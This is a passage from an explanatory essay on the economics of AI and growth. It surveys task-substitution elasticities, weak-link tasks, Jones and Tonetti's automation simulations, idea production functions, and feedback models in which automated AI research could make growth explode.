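| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

(Jones and Tonetti's draft prints 18 percent for cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19. Conversable Economist describes the same result as replacing 50 percent of economic inputs, which would give 35 percent.)

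The 19 percent figure assumes that everything outside the automated tasks stays fixed and that the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards, so it should not be read as a forecast. If those people moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double, and at σ = 0.3 the gain would rise from 19 to 48 percent. If saving then restored the old ratio of capital to output, output would reach 2.7 times its original level. Spread over twenty years, that increase would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 0.9 points for a gain of 19 percent.

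Retraining on that scale would be slow, and many office workers would not do well as electricians, so 2.7 is an upper estimate for this case. The time it takes to build capital also affects who gains. Korinek and colleagues note that while machines are scarce, their owners keep part of the benefit as a higher return. In the long run new machines lower the return again, and in standard models the productivity gains go to wages.

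Even the larger figure is a one-time gain. Once cognitive work is unlimited, further improvements to it add nothing, and output grows only as fast as the remaining tasks improve.

### How easily one task replaces another

The gain depends heavily on σ, but most available estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, which is slightly different. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. If σ between tasks were also 0.9, infinite cognitive labour would multiply output by 38.

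Much of that average reflects which results researchers publish. Imprecise studies should miss the true value in both directions, but the least precise ones tended to report the highest elasticities. This suggests that low or statistically insignificant results often went unpublished. Correcting for this bias lowers the mean to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that compare industries rather than whole countries, and to those that use data on firms' demand for capital as well as for labour. This lowered the estimate to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. They concede that judging which methods are best is partly subjective. At an elasticity of 0.6, the gain from infinite cognitive labour would be 84 percent.

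Other recent work also finds values below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and of about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025).

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is normally higher than the elasticity between tasks, σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in the tasks they have already automated, and they also automate new tasks. Both responses replace labour with capital, but only the first depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the capital-labour elasticity as an upper limit for σ and choose 0.3. Since 0.3 is Gechert and colleagues' central estimate of the capital-labour elasticity, σ could well be lower. At σ = 0.1, infinite cognitive labour would raise output by less than 5 percent.

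The second response also takes time. A farm cannot redesign its work within a season, so over short periods the automated share hardly changes and the capital-labour elasticity stays close to σ. Over the very long run, farmers went from tilling soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and eventually a satellite-guided tractor. Tilling is still done, but capital has replaced nearly all of the labour in it, so a low σ is compatible with very large shifts from labour to capital.

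Direct estimates of the elasticity between kinds of work are rarer and less consistent. Korinek and colleagues use σ = 0.5, which they trace to Humlum's 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They also cite a 2019 study by Burstein, Morales and Vogel that puts the elasticity between occupations above 1. Occupations are an imperfect stand-in for tasks. Builders and programmers are substitutes in the sense that a customer may choose between their products, but a builder still can't finish a house without wiring.

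If σ were 1 or more for all tasks, making any one of them infinitely productive would make output infinite. Computing offers a rough test because its productivity has risen so much. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, computers should have taken a growing share of income as they improved. Their share of US private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but then fell to about 3.0 percent, even though computers kept spreading to new uses. This is good evidence that computing and other work complement each other, but weaker evidence about AI that can do the other work too.

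A low σ also changes the likely explanation for labour's falling share of income. The economist Thomas Piketty argues that capital accumulation lowers labour's share, but Gechert and colleagues note that this works only if the capital-labour elasticity is above 1. Below 1, more capital per worker raises labour's share. In the task model, the share can still fall if machines take over new tasks quickly enough.

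### The last human tasks

The analysis so far holds the set of automated tasks fixed. In the long run, machines may take over more and more tasks, and the outcome depends on the last few percent.

| Tasks that people still do | Long-run growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of essential tasks, permanently | The rate at which people improve at those tasks | Rises to 100% |
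| None after some date | Linear in capital, and accelerating if machines keep improving | Falls to zero |
| A group that keeps shrinking but never disappears | Steady or accelerating, depending on the pace of automation | Can settle in between |

Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks that might stay human for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. If tasks that make up 95 percent of today's costs became infinitely productive and the rest stayed unchanged, output would rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5. Moving the released workers and capital into the last 5 percent could multiply output again by up to 20. Growth would then slow, and nearly all income would go to the people doing the last tasks, because only their work would be scarce.

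Full automation removes this ceiling and brings back the linear model, Y = BK.

In the intermediate case, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them. If that share is 1 percent, people still do 37 percent of tasks after a century and 5 percent after three. Because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, their effective labour grows at 1 percent divided by 1−σ, or 2 percent a year when σ is 0.5. Aghion and colleagues show that this can produce ordinary, steady growth. Suppose the economy saves 21 percent of its income, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and machines would produce their own value each year if the economy were fully automated. Capital's share of income then settles at one-third, and labour still earns two-thirds when it does almost none of the tasks.

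The result holds only if automation is the only kind of technical progress. When Aghion and colleagues also let machines improve, and set automation at the pace that keeps the capital share constant, growth accelerated. Automation must also be fairly slow. In the example, a fully automated economy could grow at 0.21 × 1 − 0.05, or 16 percent a year. If machines took over more than about 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year, effective labour would grow faster than 16 percent a year. Capital would then become the scarce input, and the economy would behave like the linear model even though people still did some tasks.

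### Which work is essential to growth

In a 2025 paper, Restrepo challenges the idea of a permanent weak link. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. For physical work, "computing power" also covers other inputs, such as the energy to run machines.

He then divides work into two kinds. Essential, or bottleneck, work must expand for output to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and judicial work as examples, though he says the boundary depends on future preferences and technology.

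Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the essential work. If only people did an essential task, its supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and wages for it would rise until they exceeded the cost of the machines. Suppose replacing one surgeon took $100 million of computing equipment. At the 11.7 percent gross return used earlier, hospitals would buy the equipment once surgeons earned more than $11.7 million a year.

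If an essential task were left entirely to people, it would hold back a growing AI sector, because the human workforce would not grow with it. This would be true even if people and AI specialised according to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade when each specialises in what it does relatively best.

Once machines can do all essential work, output becomes linear in computing power. The argument is easiest to follow if all work is essential:

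1. A worker at task i produces as much as 1/θ_i units of computing power, so every worker has an equivalent in computing power.
2. The economy can therefore add people and computers together into one pool of effective computing power.
3. If the pool doubles, the economy can double every task at once, and with constant returns to scale this doubles output.

If Q is computing power and all workers have the same conversion rate, output is B(Q + L/θ), which is the equipment-and-robots formula with computing power in place of capital. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, affects only B. A low σ limits growth when some tasks can expand and others can't, but here the economy can expand all of them together.

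People may keep doing supplementary work even when AI could do it, because their wages are too low to make replacing them profitable. This work adds a bounded amount to output and doesn't slow growth.

The formula describes a distant limit. Restrepo cites an early 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform 10^21 operations a second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. At those figures, 8 billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power the world's computers had then. Epoch AI finds that sales of AI chips are growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's computing power had grown at that rate from early 2023, it would take 12 to 17 years to close the gap. Comparisons with the brain are crude, and better algorithms could shorten the wait considerably. Until machines can do all the essential tasks, σ still matters and the tasks they can't do still limit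 the economy.

### Can a human-only task hold back growth?

Restrepo's assumption that computing power can replace people in everything is questionable. Thompson and colleagues object that no machine could replace an athlete, because spectators pay partly to see human struggle and achievement. Restrepo answers similar worries about therapists by arguing that more computing power can make up for a missing human touch. A system that combined the skills of the world's best therapists and was always available might be worth more to a patient than a human therapist. This argument is plausible for therapy and medicine, where people mostly want to get better, but much less so for sport.

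A task that only humans can do may not limit growth much. Suppose human performers receive 5 percent of all spending, and the economy produces 100 times as much of everything else. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between performances and other goods is 0.5, total output rises only 17-fold, and people spend 84 percent of their income on performances. If σ is 2, output rises 91-fold, and performances take 0.5 percent of income. Performances would therefore hold back growth substantially only if people were willing to spend most of their income on them.

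Thompson and colleagues generalize this point with a production function in which the value of an extra unit of any task has a ceiling, however scarce the task becomes. Such an economy can grow without limit by expanding a single task. They conclude that growth doesn't require AI to do everything, as long as it can do a set of tasks that is enough to keep output rising.

The standard formula with σ below 1 assumes that every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti's weak links are therefore permanent only if machines can never do some task at any finite cost and the value of that task rises without limit as other things become plentiful. Rewiring a building fails the first condition if robots keep improving, and professional sport probably fails the second. Caring for children and sick people comes closest to meeting both, because many people want a human to do it and spending on health and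 education tends to rise with income.

Laws could also make human work essential. If every new medicine, building or contract needed a person's approval, the number of approvals people could give would limit output no matter how well machines did the rest. A government could remove that limit by changing the law, but it might have good reasons to keep it.

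## What past automation implies about the speed of acceleration

If growth takes off only once machines can do the last essential tasks, the timing depends on how quickly automation progresses. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks in the US economy since 1950 and use that pace in a model to simulate future growth. Growth accelerates in their simulations, but this usually takes decades.

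The numbers changed several times during 2026. Jones and Tonetti circulated drafts in January and March, and the National Bureau of Economic Research published a newer version on 23 November. In the March draft, which sets σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti explain the method in detail and warn that the numbers may change.

### Where past productivity growth came from

In the model, machines and people can both get better at each task, at different speeds. Jones and Tonetti show that TFP growth then has two parts:

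TFP growth = baseline growth + α × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and anything that raises output across all tasks, such as better product quality. Machines' extra improvement helps only with the tasks they do, so the formula weights it by the capital share, α.

A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The firm gains later, as the machine keeps improving. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the machine costs half as much as the worker after about 19 years.

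Official statistics for private business give TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023 and an average capital share of 35 percent. They do not show how fast machines and people improved at their tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer it in four steps:

1. The effective work delivered by an hour of labour grew 2.3 percent a year.
2. Part of that came from automation, because it concentrates workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect is worth 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year.
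3. That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for baseline growth.
4. Machines must therefore account for all of TFP growth. Since they do only 35 percent of the work by cost, they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The third figure is an upper bound and the fourth a lower bound, assuming that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Moravec's paradox supports this assumption, because machines tend to be good at the things people do slowly.

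The official TFP figures already count schooling as an input, so a baseline of zero is consistent with workers having much more schooling than in 1950. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate today without a computer is much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate was in 1950.

The accounts also help explain why the effectiveness of capital, as conventionally measured, fell by 1.0 percent a year while computers and machine tools improved greatly. In the task model, this can happen because firms spread their machines over more and more tasks.

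### Asking a language model what machines do

No official series records the automation rate, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least a hundred tasks that were essential to a sector, existed both in 1950 and today, and could in principle be done by people. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did at roughly ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers.

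By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The automation rate was fairly steady, at just under 2 percent a year.

In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the queries many times to get margins of error. Repetition will show whether the tool gives consistent answers, but a consistent answer about factories in 1957 can still be wrong. The published instructions also look unfinished. The car industry version includes an instruction to consider what fraction of farms have automated each task, presumably left over from the agricultural version.

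### Growth without new automation

Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation has mattered by calculating what would have happened if firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks between machines and people while both went on improving at their historical rates. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would have added little to output. TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower.

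| Sector | Automation frozen in | TFP growth per year | Automation rate | Machines' lead over people (points per year, minimum) | TFP growth lost (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
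| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

Private business loses more than most individual industries mainly because its freeze starts 37 years earlier, so its losses have more time to build up. The calculation assumes that the freeze would not have changed how inventors worked. If firms had been unable to automate new tasks, inventors would probably have worked harder on making people more productive, so the true loss may have been smaller.

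Jones and Tonetti test how far the results depend on σ and on the language model's answers. For private business they find:

| Assumption | Baseline growth (maximum) | Machines' lead (minimum) | TFP growth lost (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

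(A loss of more than 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen.)

Automation accounts for most of the growth at any of these values of σ, but not if the automation rate is half what the language model estimated. Baseline growth could then explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points, and the minimum loss from freezing automation would be only about 3 percent. In software, the minimum lead of machines over people would become negative. Automation could still have been important, since these are only minimums, but the accounts would no longer show that it was. The central historical finding therefore depends heavily on the automation rate, which is the only one of these numbers that nobody has measured directly.

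### Two simulated futures

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add a supply of ideas to their model. A fixed fraction of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research spending rises with it. Jones and Tonetti assume that people save 20 percent of output, that population grows 1 percent a year, and that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year. They chose the last figure by introspection.

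In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern and machines keep their 3.6-point lead. Growth rises from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth.

The second scenario assumes that machines improve 9.5 percentage points faster than people in every industry, as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent in 2030 and nears 10 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks are never automated. In that case, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve.

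Jones and Tonetti run both scenarios with each of the three endings from the previous section, and set the permanently human share of tasks at 3 percent. In the historical scenario, the ending makes no visible difference for 75 years, because people still do many other tasks until then. Whether AI can ever do the last human tasks therefore matters much less for growth this century than how fast it takes over the others.

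The computer-industry scenario starts in 2020, and by 2026 it is already well ahead of the real economy, where productivity is still growing at about 2 percent a year. It is therefore more useful for showing what might follow once automation speeds up than for predicting when. The scenario also leaves out part of what made the computer industry exceptional, because it copies only the machines' extra growth and not the industry's baseline growth, which could have been as high as 9 percent a year.

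Later revisions made the fast scenario faster but barely changed the slow one. The table draws on the January and March drafts and on slides Jones presented in May.

| Version | Historical pace: income above trend in 2040 | In 2060 | Computer pace: growth in 2040 | Income relative to trend in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | – | – |
| March | 3% | 13% | 9.6% | 2.4 times |
| May | 4% | 15% | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

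Growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years is something that Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider extremely unlikely. Jones is open to a large acceleration over a longer period. In a journal article that appeared in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026; the company approached him after he had finished the article.)

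The assumed elasticity also fell from 0.5 in Jones and Tonetti's January slides to 0.3 in March and 0.2 in the version that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses. At 0.2, the formula gives a 19 percent gain from replacing half of all economic inputs, which explains the Conversable Economist figure that did not fit σ = 0.3 in the previous section.

Such a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) implies that breakdowns do much more damage. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites a calculation from the working paper for tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making these tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them a tenth as productive initially cuts it by 68 percent. The standard formula gives the same loss at σ = 0.2, compared with 39 percent at 0.3 and 8 percent at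 0.5.

"On impact" means before anyone has time to adjust. If firms could move workers and machines freely into the failed task, the loss at σ = 0.2 would shrink to about 6 percent. Neely gives the example of Delta, whose automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed in November 2026. Crews did the work manually, and the airline delayed more than 1,000 flights. An economy that relies on AI could therefore lose output much faster than it gained that output, especially if few people still knew how to do the work.

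### Why even an explosion starts slowly

Whether growth explodes depends on how much of an increase in output comes back through research and automation. Jones and Tonetti calculate a feedback measure, Φ, for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there. In the historical scenario it works like this:

1. Output rises by 1 percent, and research spending rises with it.
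2. The stock of ideas eventually rises by one-third of a percent. This is the returns to research (r), the percentage gain in technology from a 1 percent rise in cumulative research effort.
3. Machines become about 1.4 percent better at their tasks, and people about 0.2 percent.
4. Output per person rises by 0.95 percent, once firms have automated more tasks and people have saved enough to build the machines.

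So Φ is 0.95. Each round is slightly smaller than the one before, so growth settles at a constant rate equal to population growth multiplied by Φ/(1 − Φ). If population grows 1 percent a year, that rate is 19 percent a year. The economy approaches it extremely slowly because the rounds shrink only slightly and because ideas and machines take time to accumulate.

In the computer-industry scenario, ideas improve machines more than twice as much and Φ is 2.06, so each round is larger than the last and growth explodes.

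Jones and Tonetti use a simplified equation to show why the acceleration still takes a long time. With Φ near 2, the equation behaves almost exactly like the Type II example in the first section, in which each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. Starting from 4.2 percent growth, output becomes infinite after 23 years, and the first doubling takes about 12 of those years. The process takes about 40 years in the full simulation, because ideas and capital both have to build up.

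The value of 0.95 is close enough to 1 that small changes in the assumptions decide whether the historical scenario explodes. With the other numbers unchanged, a long-run capital share of 38 percent instead of 36 would push Φ above 1. So would a higher elasticity, as this approximation for Φ shows:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

In the March draft this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. At σ = 0.5 it would be 1.3, which fits the January draft, where the feedback was strong enough for an explosion. That explosion was still slow. Balsinde (2026) reports in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February seminar, that even with full automation, income would take about two centuries to become infinite.

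The automation rate matters as much here as in the historical accounts. If it is half the language model's estimate, and people still improve by 0.5 percent a year, Φ falls to 0.57 and long-run growth is only 1.3 percent a year, less than today. The historical scenario can therefore end in an explosion, in 19 percent growth or in a slowdown, depending on numbers that remain uncertain. It is a more robust prediction that growth will change slowly for the first few decades if AI automates work at roughly the past pace.

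### Whether AI will automate at the old pace

Bayesian Investor rejects that condition and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In his view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would show little of this. He expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around 2030, and thinks a low σ matters little once human labour is no longer the bottleneck.

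Restrepo's model supports him on σ, so the large disagreement is over the automation rate. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the share of tasks that people do would fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 12 percent by 2050 and 8 percent by 2075. For that share to fall from 19 percent to 1 percent in a decade, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, six times the rate in the computer industry.

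Bayesian Investor's main evidence is that the evaluation organisation METR finds AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and that other tests of cognitive work show similar progress. He expects physical work to follow, because he thinks robots now need mostly more data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering. This part of his argument is less certain, and much of the work left to people is physical. Jones points instead to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless cars completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. This example shows how long automating a task can take to go from a successful demonstration to everyday use, but it does not show that the next technology will also be slow, especially if a single general system can learn many jobs.

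Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure as well as its pace, arguing that it contains nothing specific to AI and that economists could have written down its main parts ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti's March draft, which came out after Coey's comments, includes the computer-industry scenario to allow for the possibility that AI breaks with the past. They regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect the actual transition to fall between them. This answers the objection about pace but leaves most of Coey's suggested changes to the model open.

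In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to focus research on the tasks that hold up production. They had that incentive in the past too, so the historical automation rate already reflects some of its effect. But the incentive should grow as the remaining human tasks take up more of total spending.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, which people could accumulate by investing in AI. Capital can already do human tasks in the model, so adding them would speed up growth only if digital workers improved faster than other machines or could do tasks that other machines cannot.

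Another suggestion is that people and machines may do the remaining tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assign each task either to people or to machines, so in their model better computers never make people better at human tasks. If AI helped electricians find faults in half the time, for example, people would improve by more than 0.5 percent a year, and growth would be faster even if people always had to do some tasks.

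Coey's remaining objections are about how the model treats research. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves everything else. It also assumes that research will keep yielding ideas as it has in the past, although AI may help scientists combine earlier results and choose better experiments. If AI raised the returns to research from one-third to one-half, Φ in the historical scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion. With growth starting at 2 percent, the simplified equation would still put infinite income more than a century away. A much earlier acceleration would require AI to speed up research far more than this, or to take over the remaining human tasks much faster than machines have so far.

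## Automating research

A machine that does research can improve its successors, which can then do more research, whereas a factory robot adds to output without improving the next robot. Most arguments for a faster acceleration than Jones and Tonetti's start from this feedback between research and better machines. The feedback builds up or dies out depending on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

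### How research effort becomes technology

Charles Jones introduced the usual idea production function in 1995:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology. It can stand for TFP in a whole economy or for something narrower, such as the number of transistors on a chip. E is research effort, the amount of work that goes into finding new ideas.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes the diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel. Teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results and have to coordinate, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers make technology grow 68 percent faster. The exponent β describes diminishing returns over time, or the fishing-out effect, in which researchers find the easy ideas first. Each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that the same number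 of researchers can achieve to a half if β = 1 and to an eighth if β = 3.

The returns to research, r, are the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that r is also the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, when both grow at constant rates. If r is 0.32, research effort has to grow 4.7 percent a year for TFP to grow 1.5 percent. If effort stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

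### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Many growth models assume that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate, which requires β = 0. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption by dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers, a ratio called research productivity. Research productivity fell sharply in almost every area studied. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

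In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research effort in the US economy as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of college-educated men. Effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while TFP growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity dropped by a factor of 41. It halved every 13 years on average, which means the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

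The economy-wide figure shows that research productivity fell overall, even though inventors kept opening up new technologies, from steam to electricity to semiconductors. New technologies therefore did not fully offset any diminishing returns within existing ones.

| Field | Period | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
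| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Chips have by far the highest returns, even though research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. This is because chip density grew about 35 percent a year. The 7 percent annual fall in research productivity is small relative to that growth, giving a β of 7/35, or 0.2. In the published article, β for the whole economy is 3.1 rather than 3.4, which makes r 0.32.

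An OECD essay on the debate that followed finds considerable agreement about these data and more disagreement about what they mean. The measure counts proportional gains, so a team that adds the same number of bushels per acre every year shows falling productivity. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They also mention other possible causes of the decline, including firms doing more research just to defend their market position. AI systems doing research would not necessarily have that problem, but they would still face a shortage of easy ideas.

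### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Human research effort grows only as fast as societies hire and train researchers. AI research effort can grow with the technology itself. The amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so if computing power stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient gives a laboratory twice as many researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, substitutes this into the idea production function, with AI doing all the research:

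growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1. If r is 2, doubling the software's efficiency takes only 1.41 times the cumulative research effort but doubles the workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.4 times the cumulative effort while the workforce has only doubled, so progress slows.

In the table, the first doubling takes one year, computing power is fixed and λ is 1.

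| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold improvement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 57 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

In the last two rows, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency becomes infinite after 9.2 and 3.4 years. Even at r = 0.8, where progress slows over time, software improves 16-fold in just over five years before the slowdown becomes severe.

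Ord's main objection to such models concerns the generation time, meaning the time it takes to design a better system and put it to work. In the bottom row, AI researchers would have to do this within 16 days by the tenth doubling, within hours by the twentieth, and eventually in no time at all. If each generation takes at least a month, for example, growth cannot reach infinity at any finite date, however large the improvement in each generation. It can still be faster than exponential. Ord shows that if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, instead of with a power of A, technology grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, which makes it a Type I explosion. The standard equation leaves out this possibility because economists chose a power of A for convenience.

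### From better technology to explosive output

Software efficiency could grow explosively without the economy doing the same. In one case that Aghion and colleagues consider, machines do all the research and people make all the goods. New ideas raise output, people turn part of the output into machines, and the machines find more ideas. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if β is below 1. Estimates for the whole economy are above 3, so on past evidence this loop would fade even with no human researchers holding it back. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that AI may be a better fisherman but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". They also give one reason for optimism. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and an AI that can absorb far more of the existing knowledge might avoid that burden.

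Output can also explode when people keep some tasks in both research and production, provided that tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas way. The condition is

f(research) × r / (labour share) > 1

where the labour share has already fallen to reflect automation in production. With half of research automated, a labour share of one-half and r = 2, the left side is 2 and output explodes. With r = 0.32 it is only 0.32.

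The last case assumes a superintelligence that improves itself without limit at cognitive work. When physical tasks are essential, output explodes only if the superintelligence also keeps raising productivity in physical work, which may be impossible for some tasks. Power plants, for example, have improved only modestly since the Second World War and face limits set by thermodynamics, while computers have become about 100 billion times faster.

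Incentives could also slow innovation. A firm that pays for research has to earn its money back before a competitor's next invention makes its product obsolete. If AI shortens that period to almost nothing and some step of the research still needs people, firms have little reason to pay them, and innovation could taper off.

### Feedback through chips and output

Returns to research differ greatly between fields, and a model with a single stock of ideas does not capture this. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model software, chips and general technology separately. Their model has a technological loop, in which research in one field supplies better tools for the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more machines.

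The loops are easiest to follow by asking what happens when AI labour rises by 1 percent:

1. Software research receives f(software) percent more effort. Software eventually improves by r(software) × f(software) percent and AI labour rises by the same amount.
2. Chip research raises AI labour by r(chips) × f(chips) percent in the same way.
3. AI also works in ordinary production. Output rises by f(output) percent once other capital has caught up, and if spending on AI chips keeps pace with output, so does AI labour.
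4. General research raises TFP by r(general) × f(general) percent. Output rises by that amount divided by the labour share, because higher output also pays for more buildings and equipment. Part of the gain again goes into AI chips.

Growth becomes explosive if the 1 percent comes back as more than 1 percent:

f(output) + r(software)·f(software) + r(chips)·f(chips) + r(general)·f(general)/(labour share) > 1

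This sum plays the same role as the feedback measure Φ in Jones and Tonetti's model. Davidson and colleagues use returns of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general technology, with a labour share of 0.6. The last two returns are the reciprocals of the β estimates for chips (0.2) and the whole economy (3.1). If AI does the same share f of the work everywhere, the left side is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53), or 7.53f, so the threshold for f is about 13 percent.

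| AI's share of the work | Output | Software | Chips | General | Sum | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.75 | never |
| 15% everywhere | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 | about 6 years |

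(The paper's main text swaps the dates for 15 and 20 percent, but more automation must bring the singularity forward.)

The threshold of 13 percent measures something different from Jones and Tonetti's much higher estimate that machines already did 81 percent of tasks in private business in 2023. Davidson and colleagues count only work done by AI labour, whose supply grows with better software and chips. Tractors and machine tools belong to ordinary capital, which already has its own share of income.

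Chips provide two-thirds of the feedback when automation is uniform. If their returns were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. The estimate of 5 comes from four decades of shrinking transistors, and other ways of improving chips may not yield returns as high.

Software matters most in the last row. At returns of exactly 1, fully automated software research reaches the threshold by itself, and 5 percent automation elsewhere raises the sum clearly above it. The sum would still exceed 1 if the returns to software were as low as 0.68. The singularity also arrives sooner than with 20 percent automation everywhere, although the sum is smaller. This is probably because better software immediately makes every existing chip more useful, whereas the other loops take effect only once new machines are built.

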